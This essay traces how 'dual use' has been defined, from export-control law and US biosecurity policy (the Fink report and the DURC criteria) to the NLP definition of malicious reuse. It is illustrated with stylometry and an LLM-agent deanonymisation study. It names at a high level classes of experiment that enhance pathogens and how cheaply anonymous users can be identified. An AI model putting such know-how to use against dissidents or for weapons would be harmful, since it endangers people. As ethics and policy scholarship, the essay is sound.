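# Dual Use as Malicious Reuse: Defining the Misuse of Research Artefacts Made Without Harmful Intent

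## What the definition says and the terms it depends on

Dual use is the long-standing problem in science and engineering that people can use the same piece of research for good or for harm. The philosopher Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could find cancer cells in a clinic or pick out targets for a weapon. Universities and funding bodies ask about dual use when they review projects, and governments regulate trade in dual-use goods.

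The term "dual use" has had competing meanings. Export-control law applies it to items that can serve both civil and military purposes. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) prefer a broader sense that covers any harmful secondary use of well-meant work. Hähnel distinguishes four definitions, ranging from a loose one used in newspapers to a legal one.

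Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *Thorny Roses*, they then defined dual use as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". Under this definition, a case counts as dual use only if someone made the artefact in good faith and someone later used it deliberately to hurt people.

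### Artefact, intent, use and harm

An artefact is a product of research that other people can take and use. Kaffee and colleagues name code, data and models, and add methods, analyses and interfaces in their survey form. Some artefacts take more work to misuse than others. Righetti and Boulanin, who write about robotics, note that a theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a mature software package.

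The definition involves a developer, who makes and releases the artefact, and a reuser, who later applies it to a purpose of their own. Usually these are different people who never meet, though the wording doesn't require this. For example, a company could write a program for historians and years later sell it to a police force.

Dual use in this sense requires a developer without harmful intent and a reuser with it. If the developer meant harm from the start, the artefact is a harmful product. Reuse by someone who meant no harm is accidental or careless, not malicious.

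Reuse is also an act, so a program that sits unused on a server has not been reused. It still has misuse potential, the capacity to be misused whether or not anyone has done so. Researchers who want to prevent harm have to work with potential, because the act comes later and they can't control it. The checklist that Kaffee and colleagues attach to their definition therefore asks what people *could* do with an artefact, for instance whether companies or governments could use it for surveillance.

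The primary use of an artefact is what its developer made it for, or what people mainly use it for. Any other use is secondary. Kaffee and colleagues place dual use among the secondary uses, so *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) reads their definition as covering misuse that violates the intended purpose of a technology. People also often find harmless secondary uses for software.

Finally, harm means the negative effects that members of the affected groups perceive. Any group in society can suffer it, but the definition singles out marginalised groups. Kaffee and colleagues narrow the idea further by distinguishing violence from sanction. They use "sanction" to mean violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government penalty for breaking the rules on the use of a technology. Their definition concentrates on violence proper, which is harm that those in power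 do not regard as justified.

The definition also excludes unintended harm. The paper's example is machine translation that handles gender unequally because its training data reflect an unequal society. Work whose main use is already harmful is excluded too, and the example is software that predicts recidivism (whether a person will offend again).

### One program in four situations

A single program can illustrate all of these terms. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, observed that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can help establish the origin of historic texts but can also endanger the anonymity of political dissenters. The grid below extends their remark to four cases. It is an illustration made for this text and does not come from the literature on dual use.

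*Stylometry and forensic science* (Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps by which a program of this kind works. The analyst first chooses and counts features of style, such as the length of words or the frequency of short runs of characters or of small words like prepositions and articles. Writers mostly choose these features unconsciously, but a writer who wants to fool the analyst can alter them, more easily for words than for characters. The analyst then compares the counts for the unsigned text with those for texts by known authors and looks for the closest match. Researchers have proposed more than a thousand features without agreeing on the best, and accuracy tends to fall as the number of candidate authors grows. The two steps are the same regardless of who wrote the text or why the analyst wants to identify the writer.

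**(a) A historian dates a text.** This is the intended use, and an old one. The word "stylometry" first appeared in Wincenty Lutosławski's work on the order in which Plato wrote his dialogues. In a modern case, *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) examines 50 chapters from the first nine books of the Bible, which scholars assign to three groups: the oldest layer of Deuteronomy, the so-called Deuteronomistic History and the Priestly texts. The researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form, counted the forms, and measured how far each chapter's frequencies differ from each group's. They then used a statistical test to rule out any group that fit badly, and assigned the chapter to the best match among the remaining groups, or to none if all were ruled out.

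The team found that the first two groups are much closer to each other than to the Priestly texts, which agrees with what biblical scholars already thought. They then applied the method to chapters of disputed authorship. Since scholars assign each group to a rough period, attributing a chapter to a group also gives evidence of its date. Attribution cannot harm the writers of these chapters, who died more than two thousand years ago.

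**(b) A secret police force unmasks a dissident.** Suppose the historian's program from case (a) is free to download. A secret police force runs the same code on an anonymous blog and the signed writings of two hundred suspects, then arrests the person whose style best matches the blog's. This is dual use as Kaffee and colleagues define it, because the developer meant no harm, the reuser intends harm, and the use is a secondary one.

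The police would describe the arrest as law enforcement, and so as a sanction. The grid classifies it as harm because the dissident and other people who write under a false name perceive it that way. The definition does not specify which view prevails when the two conflict.

Researchers have worried about this case since 2000, when Rao and Rohatgi first raised the threat to internet users' anonymity at a security conference, according to the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023). People who build the tools now acknowledge the threat too. The ethics note in *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024), which presents a dataset for attributing academic papers, calls the technique dual-use, with plagiarism detection among its benefits and the exposure of whistleblowers among its dangers. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system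 that combines counts of stylistic features with a large language model's reasoning, and lists journalists and researchers on sensitive subjects among the people who rely on anonymity.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) give the best measure of how cheaply anonymous internet users can now be identified. They collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the direct identifiers, and had a language-model agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 per cent), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars. They warn that governments could use such methods against dissidents, journalists and activists.

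One caution is that the methods rely mainly on what people write about, such as jobs, places and interests, and much less on style. Another is that people who once linked an account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. The experiment shows that the methods could be misused, but it does not document a police force using them this way.

**(c) The program misidentifies dialect speakers.** A forum moderator uses the same program to catch a banned user who has returned under a new name. The developer tuned it on standard written English, and it mistakes speakers of one dialect for one another, so the moderator bans the wrong person. Neither the developer nor the moderator wanted this, so the harm is unintended, whether the use is primary or secondary.

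There is indirect evidence for this kind of error. In *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) tested authorship attribution on Reddit comments with groups of 4, 8 and 16 suspects. When the true author was among the suspects, they found no sign that native language, gender or age affected the rate of mistakes. They then removed the true author, which forced the program to pick an innocent person. It tended to pick someone who shared the author's native language, gender or generation, most consistently in the larger groups. This second setup is closer to real life, where a moderator seldom knows that the culprit is among the suspects. The study tested native language, not dialect, so the dialect version of the case is an extrapolation.

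Some people also run a higher risk than others. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, counted how often five models ranked people among the most likely authors of texts they had not written. The models made this error more often for writers whose style was close to the average of the whole pool. In a criminal investigation, being ranked among the likely authors can be enough to bring a person unwelcome scrutiny.

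**(d) A ministry commissions the program to unmask dissidents.** The police use the program exactly as its makers planned. This is primary harmful use, since there is no secondary purpose and the developer cannot claim innocence of the primary one. The case would stay in the same row even if a contractor sincerely believed that the dissidents were terrorists, because Kaffee and colleagues exclude tasks whose main use is harmful as well as those whose main use is malicious. The code could be identical to that in case (b), and the same person could be jailed, but the program was written for a different purpose.

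| Case | Developer's purpose | User's purpose | Kind of use | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Historian dates a text | Scholarship | Scholarship | Primary | Intended use |
| (b) Secret police unmasks a dissident | Scholarship | Persecution | Secondary | Dual use |
| (c) Moderator bans the wrong dialect speaker | Scholarship | Enforcing forum rules | Primary or secondary | Unintended harm |
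| (d) Ministry commissions the program | Unmasking dissidents | Persecution | Primary | Primary harmful use |

### What depends on the label

The label affects practical decisions, including which projects get reviewed. Ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in an experiment. A study of old texts has no participants, and Hovy and Spruit note that work on existing collections of text is unlikely to attract a board's attention. The historian's program would probably pass without discussion unless the review form included a question about later misuse.

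Some forms cover this kind of misuse under a different name. The ethics form of Unimore, the university of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy, has one question about dual-use items and other items that need an authorisation, and a separate question about the potential for misuse of research results. The program's author would most likely answer no to the first and yes to the second. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research* also uses "misuse" for the risk that others will put research to unethical purposes, even though the researchers usually mean well. This is close to what Kaffee and colleagues call dual use. A researcher who knows only one of the two vocabularies could easily give the wrong answer on a form.

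The next question after review is what to restrict. The EU's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a guidance note for grant applicants, mentions research into the weak points of airports, which could help to protect them or to plan an attack. It suggests measures such as classifying some results, publishing only part of the work, vetting staff, working with dummy data and regulating exports. Righetti and Boulanin stress that there are many options between releasing everything and withholding everything. A developer can release a system in stages, give access only to known researchers, ship a version with fewer functions, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses. For the most serious risks, they also consider pausing the work or not publishing it.

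Lermen and colleagues had to make this choice about their own research. They published the paper, arguing that the capability already exists in widely available models and that users and platforms need to know about it. But they held back the agent, the exact prompts, the matching code and the processed data, because releasing the code would have made it trivial to attack real anonymous profiles.

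Kaffee and colleagues concede that restricting access can obstruct legitimate purposes, and in the running example the historian loses the program. Restriction is also the wrong remedy for some of the other cases. In case (c), the moderator would still ban the dialect speaker even if the secret police could not get the code. The speaker needs a program tested on dialect and a moderator who knows how often it errs. In case (d), the restriction would have to apply to the commission itself, since the ministry already owns the code.

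The label also affects whom people hold responsible. In case (b) the obvious culprit is the secret police, and a developer can say that someone else chose to do wrong. But in a 2022 survey of the NLP field that Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. Hovy and Spruit take the milder position that researchers may not be directly responsible for consequences they did not intend, but can acknowledge the questionable practices their work makes possible and lead an informed discussion of them.

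The bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects to starting from what researchers intended. He argues that intent accounts for only a small part of the responsibility, because harm also arises as research circulates and other people repurpose it. On that view, an inquiry into case (b) would cover whoever passed the program from the programmer to the police, as well as the programmer and the police themselves.

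## From civil and military goods to research open to misuse, 1993 to 2007

The older, civil-military meaning of dual use comes from defence policy and trade law, and does not concern anyone's guilt or innocence. After 2001, biologists and security officials in the United States began to use the term for well-meant research that somebody could turn into a weapon.

### The civil-military definition

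河村 and 標葉 (2020), in *萌芽的科学技術をめぐるデュアルユース問題を考えるために*, trace dual-use technology policy to the Reagan administration. The US Department of Defense had come to see its reliance on a separate arms industry as inefficient, and its officials regarded dual use as an advantage. The department looked for civilian technologies that the armed forces could easily adopt and promoted joint development between the civilian and military sectors.

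Dual use was a problem for export-control officials because a foreign state could buy a machine for a factory and use it to build a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, addressed this problem in a 1993 study of the technologies underlying weapons of mass destruction, many of which also had civil uses. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021) lists a first common European regulation on dual-use "goods" in 1994 and another on dual-use "items" in 2009.

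Article 2 of the European Union's current law, Regulation 2021/821, defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", and expressly includes software and technology. The definition also covers items that can be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Suppose the programmer who wrote the historian's stylometry program works at a university in Italy and wants to email it to a colleague outside the EU. The official summary of the law, EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, counts researchers among exporters, and the regulation treats sending software by email as an export. The program fits the definition because it can help to date a Platonic dialogue and an army's intelligence service could use it to work out who wrote an intercepted order. It fits whether or not an army wants the program,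 the programmer foresaw a military use or the colleague is trustworthy.

If the program fits the definition, the next step is to check whether it is listed in Annex I, a long list that includes nuclear materials, electronics, computers, lasers and navigation equipment. Anyone who exports a listed item needs an authorisation, but the programmer can normally send an unlisted program without one.

There are exceptions, and these do involve intent. Under Article 4, an exporter needs an authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities warn that it is or may be intended for any of three purposes:

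- weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military equipment that left an EU country without authorisation.

An exporter who already knows of such a plan must report it. The rule depends on the item's planned use after the sale, regardless of why the developer made it.

Article 5 applies the same procedure to surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Design purpose matters here, because the article covers only tools "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". This is nearly the reverse of the malicious-reuse definition. If a foreign secret police force repurposed the historian's program, Kaffee and colleagues would clearly count this as dual use, but Article 5 would not cover the program because nobody designed it for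 surveillance. A program that a ministry commissions to unmask dissidents is a much better candidate for Article 5, though Kaffee and colleagues exclude it because its primary use is harmful. Member states can close part of this gap by requiring an authorisation for other unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights.

The regulation does not treat military use as wrong in itself. Its main instrument is a licence, and exporters can send many listed items to Canada, Japan, Norway, the United States and six other countries under a general authorisation. The military clause of Article 4 applies only to embargoed destinations. A firm that sells an unlisted sensor to the Norwegian army has made a dual-use item in the legal sense, but neither the firm nor the army has misused it under the law.

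### From technologies to experiments

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists published an experiment that did not fit this framework well. *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences* (Bezuidenhout and Rappert, 2012) recounts that the group wanted a vaccine to make rodents infertile, because rodents were destroying crops. They inserted a gene for the immune-system protein interleukin-4 into the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The scientists saw that someone might do the same to smallpox, and they drew attention to the danger themselves. An export official could have controlled a shipment of the virus, but the troubling product was knowledge that a journal had published.

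That summer the US National Academy of Sciences began to consider a review of dual-use biotechnology, partly because of the mousepox result. In the autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and sickened 17 others. The National Research Council, the academies' research arm, then convened a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, appeared in late 2003 with a publication date of 2004.

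The committee was concerned with "the intentional use of biotechnology for destructive purposes". It described a dilemma in which the same technologies can serve human health legitimately and bioterrorists illegitimately. For Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the report marks the point at which concern moved from technologies to research. Earlier policies had tried to stop the spread of equipment and materials. The Fink committee looked at what scientists might find out, and named seven classes of experiment that call for discussion before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full. These are experiments that would:

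1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen to escape diagnostic tests;
7. help someone to turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox experiment falls under the first and third classes. Each class describes an experiment's result, whatever the scientist's purpose, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons designer could both plan an experiment in class four. The committee assumed that the researcher meant well and that the intent to harm lay with "hostile individuals or nations" that might subvert the work.

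The committee did not recommend secrecy as the general answer. Fink wrote in the preface that open communication offers the best security against bioterrorism, because defences also depend on fast progress in biology. Bezuidenhout and Rappert report that sceptics questioned the size of the threat, arguing that attacks had been few and that even well-funded groups and states had struggled to make weapons from pathogens. The anthrax letters support the sceptics only if the threat is measured by deaths, because they killed few people but caused much disruption and expense.

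### The criterion for research of concern

The Fink committee asked for a national advisory board, and the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005. Because almost any work in biology has some potential for misuse, the board separated dual-use research, which covers anything that could be used for both good and harm, from a much smaller category, dual use research of concern (DURC).

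A working group wrote the criterion for this category in NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006). Research meets it if, on current understanding, its "reasonably anticipated" results include knowledge, products or technologies that, if "directly misapplied by others", could threaten people's health, farming, plant or animal life, the wider environment, or equipment and supplies. The board kept this criterion in its proposed oversight framework of 2007, except for changes to some items on the list of threatened things. The bioethicist David Resnik soon criticised the wording.

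Each qualifier cuts down the number of projects that a reviewer has to worry about.

**"Reasonably anticipated"** sets a standard of foresight. A reviewer need not show that misuse has happened or that anyone is planning it, but a far-fetched scenario is not enough. "Based on current understanding" ties the judgement to what people know at the time, so a project can become DURC later if a related discovery makes its results more dangerous. The draft calls for a judgement about the "probability or foreseeability" of misuse, but these are different, since a virologist can foresee that a method would work on smallpox without knowing how probable it is that someone will try.

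"Directly misapplied" concerns how much further work separates a result from harm. On an ordinary reading, a recipe for a more contagious virus qualifies, but a basic finding about how proteins fold does not, even if a weapons programme might build on it after years of work. The draft adds that the misapplication must be broad enough to threaten national security.

The phrase **"by others"** implies that the wrongdoer is someone other than the researcher. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, makes the same assumption. The worry it describes is about research "intended to enhance scientific understanding and public health" whose results could make biological weapons more effective.

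This is already close to the malicious-reuse definition, since both involve an innocent developer and someone else who reuses the work to cause harm. But Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as an act of reuse, while the board classified research by its potential for misuse, before anyone had misused it.

The board's draft also names seven kinds of result that deserve special care. Most overlap with the Fink classes, but the board added results that make a population more susceptible to a disease, create a new pathogen or bring back an extinct one. Scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus the year before. Only one entry depends on the researcher's reasons, because it is limited to work that disrupts immunity "without clinical and/or agricultural justification".

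Later writers often attribute different wording to the board. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, credits it with a definition that includes the phrase "a significant threat with broad potential consequences". That wording comes from the policy that the US government issued in March 2012, after a dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, compare the two texts. The government narrowed the category by requiring a significant threat, and it dropped the words "by others". They suggest two reasons for the omission: the person whom investigators held responsible for the anthrax letters was a scientist, and scientists might also misapply their own research by accident. If the second reason is right, the 2012 definition no longer requires malice.

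The qualifiers proved hard to apply. Under the 2012 policy, a reviewer checked whether a project used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, then whether it involved one of seven kinds of experiment, then whether it met the DURC definition. The reviewer weighed risks against benefits only after these checks. Lev and Samimian-Darash object that the policy gave this last task to scientists, who can judge how much harm a misused result would do, and perhaps how hard it would be to misuse, but not how likely misuse is. The likelihood depends on who has hostile plans and what skills they have, which only intelligence agencies know and are unlikely to share. Scientists who guess may approve dangerous work or hold back useful work that nobody would have misused.

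Marris and colleagues dispute the word "directly", or at least the assumption behind it. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and teamwork and cannot get from a journal article. A weapon also requires separate organisations for development, production and testing, and studies of the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes found that such needs held them back. If this is right, published results seldom lead directly to a weapon. The argument is strongest for a lone amateur and weaker for a trained insider, who already has the tacit knowledge.

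### Two senses of dual use and two readings of misuse

Rath, Ischi and Perkins (2014), in *Evolution of Different Dual-use Concepts in International and National Law*, find four contrasts in treaties, export laws and codes of conduct: civilian and military, peaceful and non-peaceful, legitimate and illegitimate, benevolent and malevolent. Only the civilian-military contrast involves no judgement about the use. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on the contrast between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes. It lets a laboratory keep a dangerous agent for protection against disease but not for hostile purposes.

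河村 and 標葉 group the various meanings of dual use into two senses, one about civil and military use and the other about good and bad use. They note that American writers remained aware that the second sense grew out of the first, while people in Japan tend to discuss the two separately. Both senses apply when a terrorist group makes a weapon from a medical technique. Only the first applies when an army buys civilian trucks, because nothing is misused. A criminal who uses a research tool for fraud misuses it but has no military purpose, so only the second sense applies.

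Defining dual use in terms of good and bad uses leaves open what counts as bad. 河村 and 標葉 contrast a narrow and a broad answer. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker gave the narrow one in 2012, defining misuse as a deliberate violation of existing international law, such as the law of armed conflict. He distinguished misuse from "harm", which included accidents and social disruption. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology had given the broad one in 2009, counting any deliberately unethical use of science, civil or military, as misuse.

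The narrow reading lets a reviewer check a planned use against a treaty, but treaties have gaps. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals, such as tear gas, for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces used a derivative of the opioid fentanyl to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and 129 people died. One of Tucker's scenarios of misuse is developing stronger incapacitating agents to exploit this exception. A use that stays within a legal exception does not seem to violate the law, so his list of scenarios is broader than his definition.

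Both readings exclude unintended harm, as the malicious-reuse definition later would. They differ over cases like that of a secret police force identifying a dissident from a blog. The broad reading covers this because the use is deliberate and unethical. The narrow reading would require a reviewer to find a rule of international law that the police had broken, and the law of armed conflict would seldom provide one in peacetime.

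### Both senses in late 2026

The civil-military definition remains EU law. In the United States, DURC is no longer the framework for federal oversight of biology, though researchers have meanwhile applied the idea to language models. A 2024 policy had combined oversight of DURC with oversight of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that policy. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, the White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. The government released it on 28 July and scheduled it to take effect in mid-November.

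The new policy restricts two categories of research, neither of which has "dual use" in its name. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* describes dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties, and international research of concern as work that takes place in foreign countries of concern or involves foreign entities of concern. The policy bans federal funding for the first category and, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), introduces stricter review and reporting for all life-science research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

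According to the Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), the ban covers seven kinds of gain-of-function work. They include making pathogens more transmissible and reviving extinct ones, which the board had singled out for careful review in 2006. The report presents the policy as a response to the fear that a dangerous agent might escape from a laboratory by accident. Such an escape can happen without anyone reusing the research to do harm, so the policy covers a kind of harm that the 2007 criterion largely left out.

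Scientists complain that the policy's wording is vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said it could turn out too lax or too strict. There is already some evidence that it could be too strict. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the earlier order, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Research funders can treat civil-military dual use as a goal, much as the Pentagon did in the 1980s. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on options for increasing support for research with dual-use potential, by which it meant work useful for both civil and defence purposes. An applicant could therefore present dual use as a strength in a funding proposal and still have to declare misuse potential as a risk in the ethics review.

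Estonia provides some evidence that funded research can move in this direction without open talk of war. In *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, Gao and Ding (2026) examined 17,952 Estonian project records from 2000 to 2019. They collected abstracts on war, crisis and dual-use technology, matched them by field and year with ordinary abstracts, and identified the words that distinguished the two groups. They then scored each project on how closely its vocabulary resembled that of the dual-use texts and, separately, that of texts explicitly about war.

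After war began in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2014, the dual-use scores were generally higher than in 2013, but the scores for explicit war language did not rise. Because the scores measure vocabulary, they cannot show whether funders were seeking dual-use projects or applicants had started to describe similar work in different words.

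## The search for a definition neither too wide nor too narrow, 2007 to 2010

The US advisory board wrote its 2007 criterion for people who review biology projects. In the same year, philosophers and bioethicists began to argue in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* about what "dual use" means. By 2010 the exchange had produced a definition that could apply in any field.

### A description without a boundary

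Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe a dilemma that arises because "one and the same piece of scientific research" can sometimes be used for harm as well as good. Their example is the mousepox experiment, where there were good reasons both to go ahead and not to. The researcher in such a case typically intends only good, but other people may steal a dangerous agent or use the results for bioterrorism, war or blackmail.

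They then separate several ideas that the phrase "dual use" conflates. A drug company that secretly spread a disease to sell the cure would have a harmful civilian purpose, and an army that studied how an enemy might spray a pathogen, in order to protect people, might have a good military one. They also distinguish original users, who apply the results as the researchers intended, from secondary users, who have another purpose. This distinction is close to the one between developer and reuser in the malicious-reuse definition.

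Miller and Selgelid's notion of a "design-purpose" is harder to apply. A scientist might design an experiment to show how a vaccine can fail, with the further aim of improving the vaccine. A terrorist who wants the vaccine to fail during an attack seeks the same result that the scientist set out to produce. They treat the terrorist's purpose as different, but that works only if "purpose" includes the scientist's further aim.

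A reviewer still cannot tell from these definitions where the category of dual-use research ends. Miller and Selgelid adopted the Fink committee's seven classes of experiment and listed four other possible classes, including the genetic sequencing of pathogens, which is routine work in many laboratories.

### Resnik's test

In a letter, *What is "Dual Use" Research?* (2008), the bioethicist David Resnik praised the article's overview of policy but complained that it never clearly defines its central term. This is a little harsh, since Miller and Selgelid carefully distinguish purposes and users, but he was right that they had set no limit on the term. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, still wrote broadly of well-intentioned research that can serve good and harmful purposes, and Marris and colleagues later quoted the 2007 wording as typical of the prevailing view.

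Resnik proposed that a definition should be neither too narrow nor too wide, and he judged both faults by their effect on oversight. A narrow definition lets scientists and officials overlook dangerous work. His example is a 2005 paper that presented a mathematical model of an attack on the US milk supply. The research involved no dangerous microbes or chemicals, so a definition based on a list of agents would have missed it. The US health department heard of the paper and asked the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to print it. The editors met the officials but published it anyway, because they judged that it would help health agencies prevent or limit an attack and that this benefit far outweighed the risk. Resnik also mentions research that could help someone damage buildings, computer networks or power grids.

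A wide definition that covered even benign work with only a remote chance of misuse would give scientists more paperwork for little gain in safety. They already needed approval for experiments on people and animals, followed biosafety rules and underwent financial audits.

Resnik found the advisory board's criterion helpful but thought that "reasonably anticipated" and "threat" needed clarification. He asked whether a reviewer reasonably anticipates misuse when its chance is anything above zero, or only at 5 or 10 per cent. He also asked whether a threat requires the loss of one life, ten or a hundred, or of one million dollars, ten million or a hundred million, and left both questions for others to answer.

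These questions are hard to answer because probability and loss have to be considered together. A 5 per cent chance of ten deaths and a 0.5 per cent chance of a hundred deaths both have an expected loss of half a life. A rule that ignored any risk below 1 per cent would catch only the smaller disaster, and a rule that ignored any loss below fifty lives would catch only the larger one. A rule could instead limit the expected loss, but reviewers would still have to estimate the probability of misuse.

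The philosopher Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, sets no numerical threshold for risk. He argues that a dual-use problem arises when the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether a person may go ahead. This ties the definition to the moral difficulty, but reviewers who disagree about what is permissible will also disagree about which projects qualify. In biology, at least, the problem of definition was still unsolved by the mid-2010s. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the term had failed to mark out clearly which research might need extra scrutiny.

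### Research, technologies and artefacts

The philosopher John Forge took up Resnik's challenge in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009). He assumes that if an item is labelled dual-use, someone needs to regulate it, and the scientists and engineers who work on it need to be aware of their responsibilities.

Earlier writers had applied the term to experiments, research, technologies and products without explaining how these are related. Forge reduces them to three kinds of item. Research is finding out how to do something, including through experiments and the development of prototypes. A technology is the resulting knowledge, such as the plans, designs or blueprints for making a thing or running a process. An artefact is the physical thing. His "artefact" is therefore narrower than the "research artefact" of Kaffee and colleagues. A program is closer to his "technology", since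 it consists of instructions, but he did not write with software in mind.

His example of a dual-use technology comes from a report by the British Medical Association. Pest controllers had a technique for spraying bacteria against gypsy moths, and somebody could use the same technique to spray anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. Research that leads to a dual-use technology is itself dual use, even if nobody realised it at the time.

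His example of a dual-use artefact is ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can also be used in home-made bombs. He had once thought that only knowledge should count as dual use. But Australia and Saudi Arabia already controlled the supply of ammonium nitrate because they feared bombs, in effect treating it as a dual-use item, and he came to think that leaving artefacts out would be arbitrary.

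The fertiliser can be dual use even if the knowledge of how to make it is not. The chemistry is at first-year university level, and the industrial process is so widely known that restricting it would achieve little. The spray and the fertiliser also lead to different kinds of weapon. A group with the right knowledge can design a purpose-built weapon, whereas fertiliser, nails, batteries and mobile phones go into improvised ones. The groups are likely to differ as well, because people with the skill to make a weapon from anthrax would probably not be buying large amounts of fertiliser. A failure to control knowledge also lasts longer, because nobody can take back published instructions for a weapon, whereas a shop that sells fertiliser to the wrong customer can still refuse the next one.

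If a definition of dual use includes artefacts, it is hard to exclude everyday items such as nails and batteries, which can be used in improvised weapons. Forge suggests that a component of such a weapon can count as dual use only if someone can regulate its supply. He admits that this is imprecise, since it does not settle how hard a government must try to regulate an item before it may stop trying. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because officials want the label to help them decide what to regulate, but they must know what they can regulate before they apply it.

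### Risk, threat and values

Forge ties the label "dual use" to circumstances, so an item can gain or lose it. He rejects the mere possibility of harm as a test because almost anything could do harm in theory, and nobody could control a category that large.

For artefacts, the relevant circumstance is threat. A threat exists if some group intends the bad use, and its level depends on how likely the group is to be able to carry it out. Forge applies this to air travel in a footnote, saying that scissors are dual use from the security screen until the passenger leaves baggage claim.

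He prefers to speak of risk for research findings, meaning some likelihood that people will use them to design weapons, because a test based on threats would leave out much of the nuclear physics that governments most want to protect. When he wrote, no group smaller than a state could make a nuclear weapon, and states seldom threaten to use one.

An item can involve both a risk and a threat. Suppose a terrorist group could adapt a finished spraying technique with little further work. There is a risk that the group will get the technique and the tools, and a threat that it will then use the product to attack people. If the group never gets the technique, it cannot carry out the attack. Forge concludes that controls work best early, while the danger still consists of knowledge.

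Applying the definition involves values, because people have to judge which uses are good and which are bad. He points out that people who condemn more things may therefore recognise fewer dual-use items, since an item whose main purpose is bad doesn't count as dual use. A pacifist would call a missile's guidance system simply bad, while someone who approves of national defence could call it dual use, as a good thing that a terrorist might steal and use for a bad purpose.

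The fertiliser example shows how the label can change while the item stays the same. A wholesaler might sell identical bags of ammonium nitrate to farmers in Northern Ireland and Iceland. In 2009, Forge judged that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland was lower than ten years earlier, and he assumed that Iceland faced none. The table adds the assumption that the threat in 1999 was great enough to count.

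| Place and year | Main purpose | Threat of an improvised bomb | Dual use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1999 | Feeding crops | Higher | Yes |
| Northern Ireland, 2009 | Feeding crops | Lower | Only if the remaining threat is great enough |
| Iceland, 2009 | Feeding crops | None | No |

A regulator would find this awkward to apply. A bomb-maker could buy the fertiliser in Iceland and ship it to where an attack is planned, so the place of sale is a poor guide. The threat also depends on what a group intends, even if the police don't know about it, so the fertiliser could be dual use for months before anyone could tell. The EU's export list is easier to apply because it covers an item whoever the buyer is, but it also catches many harmless sales.

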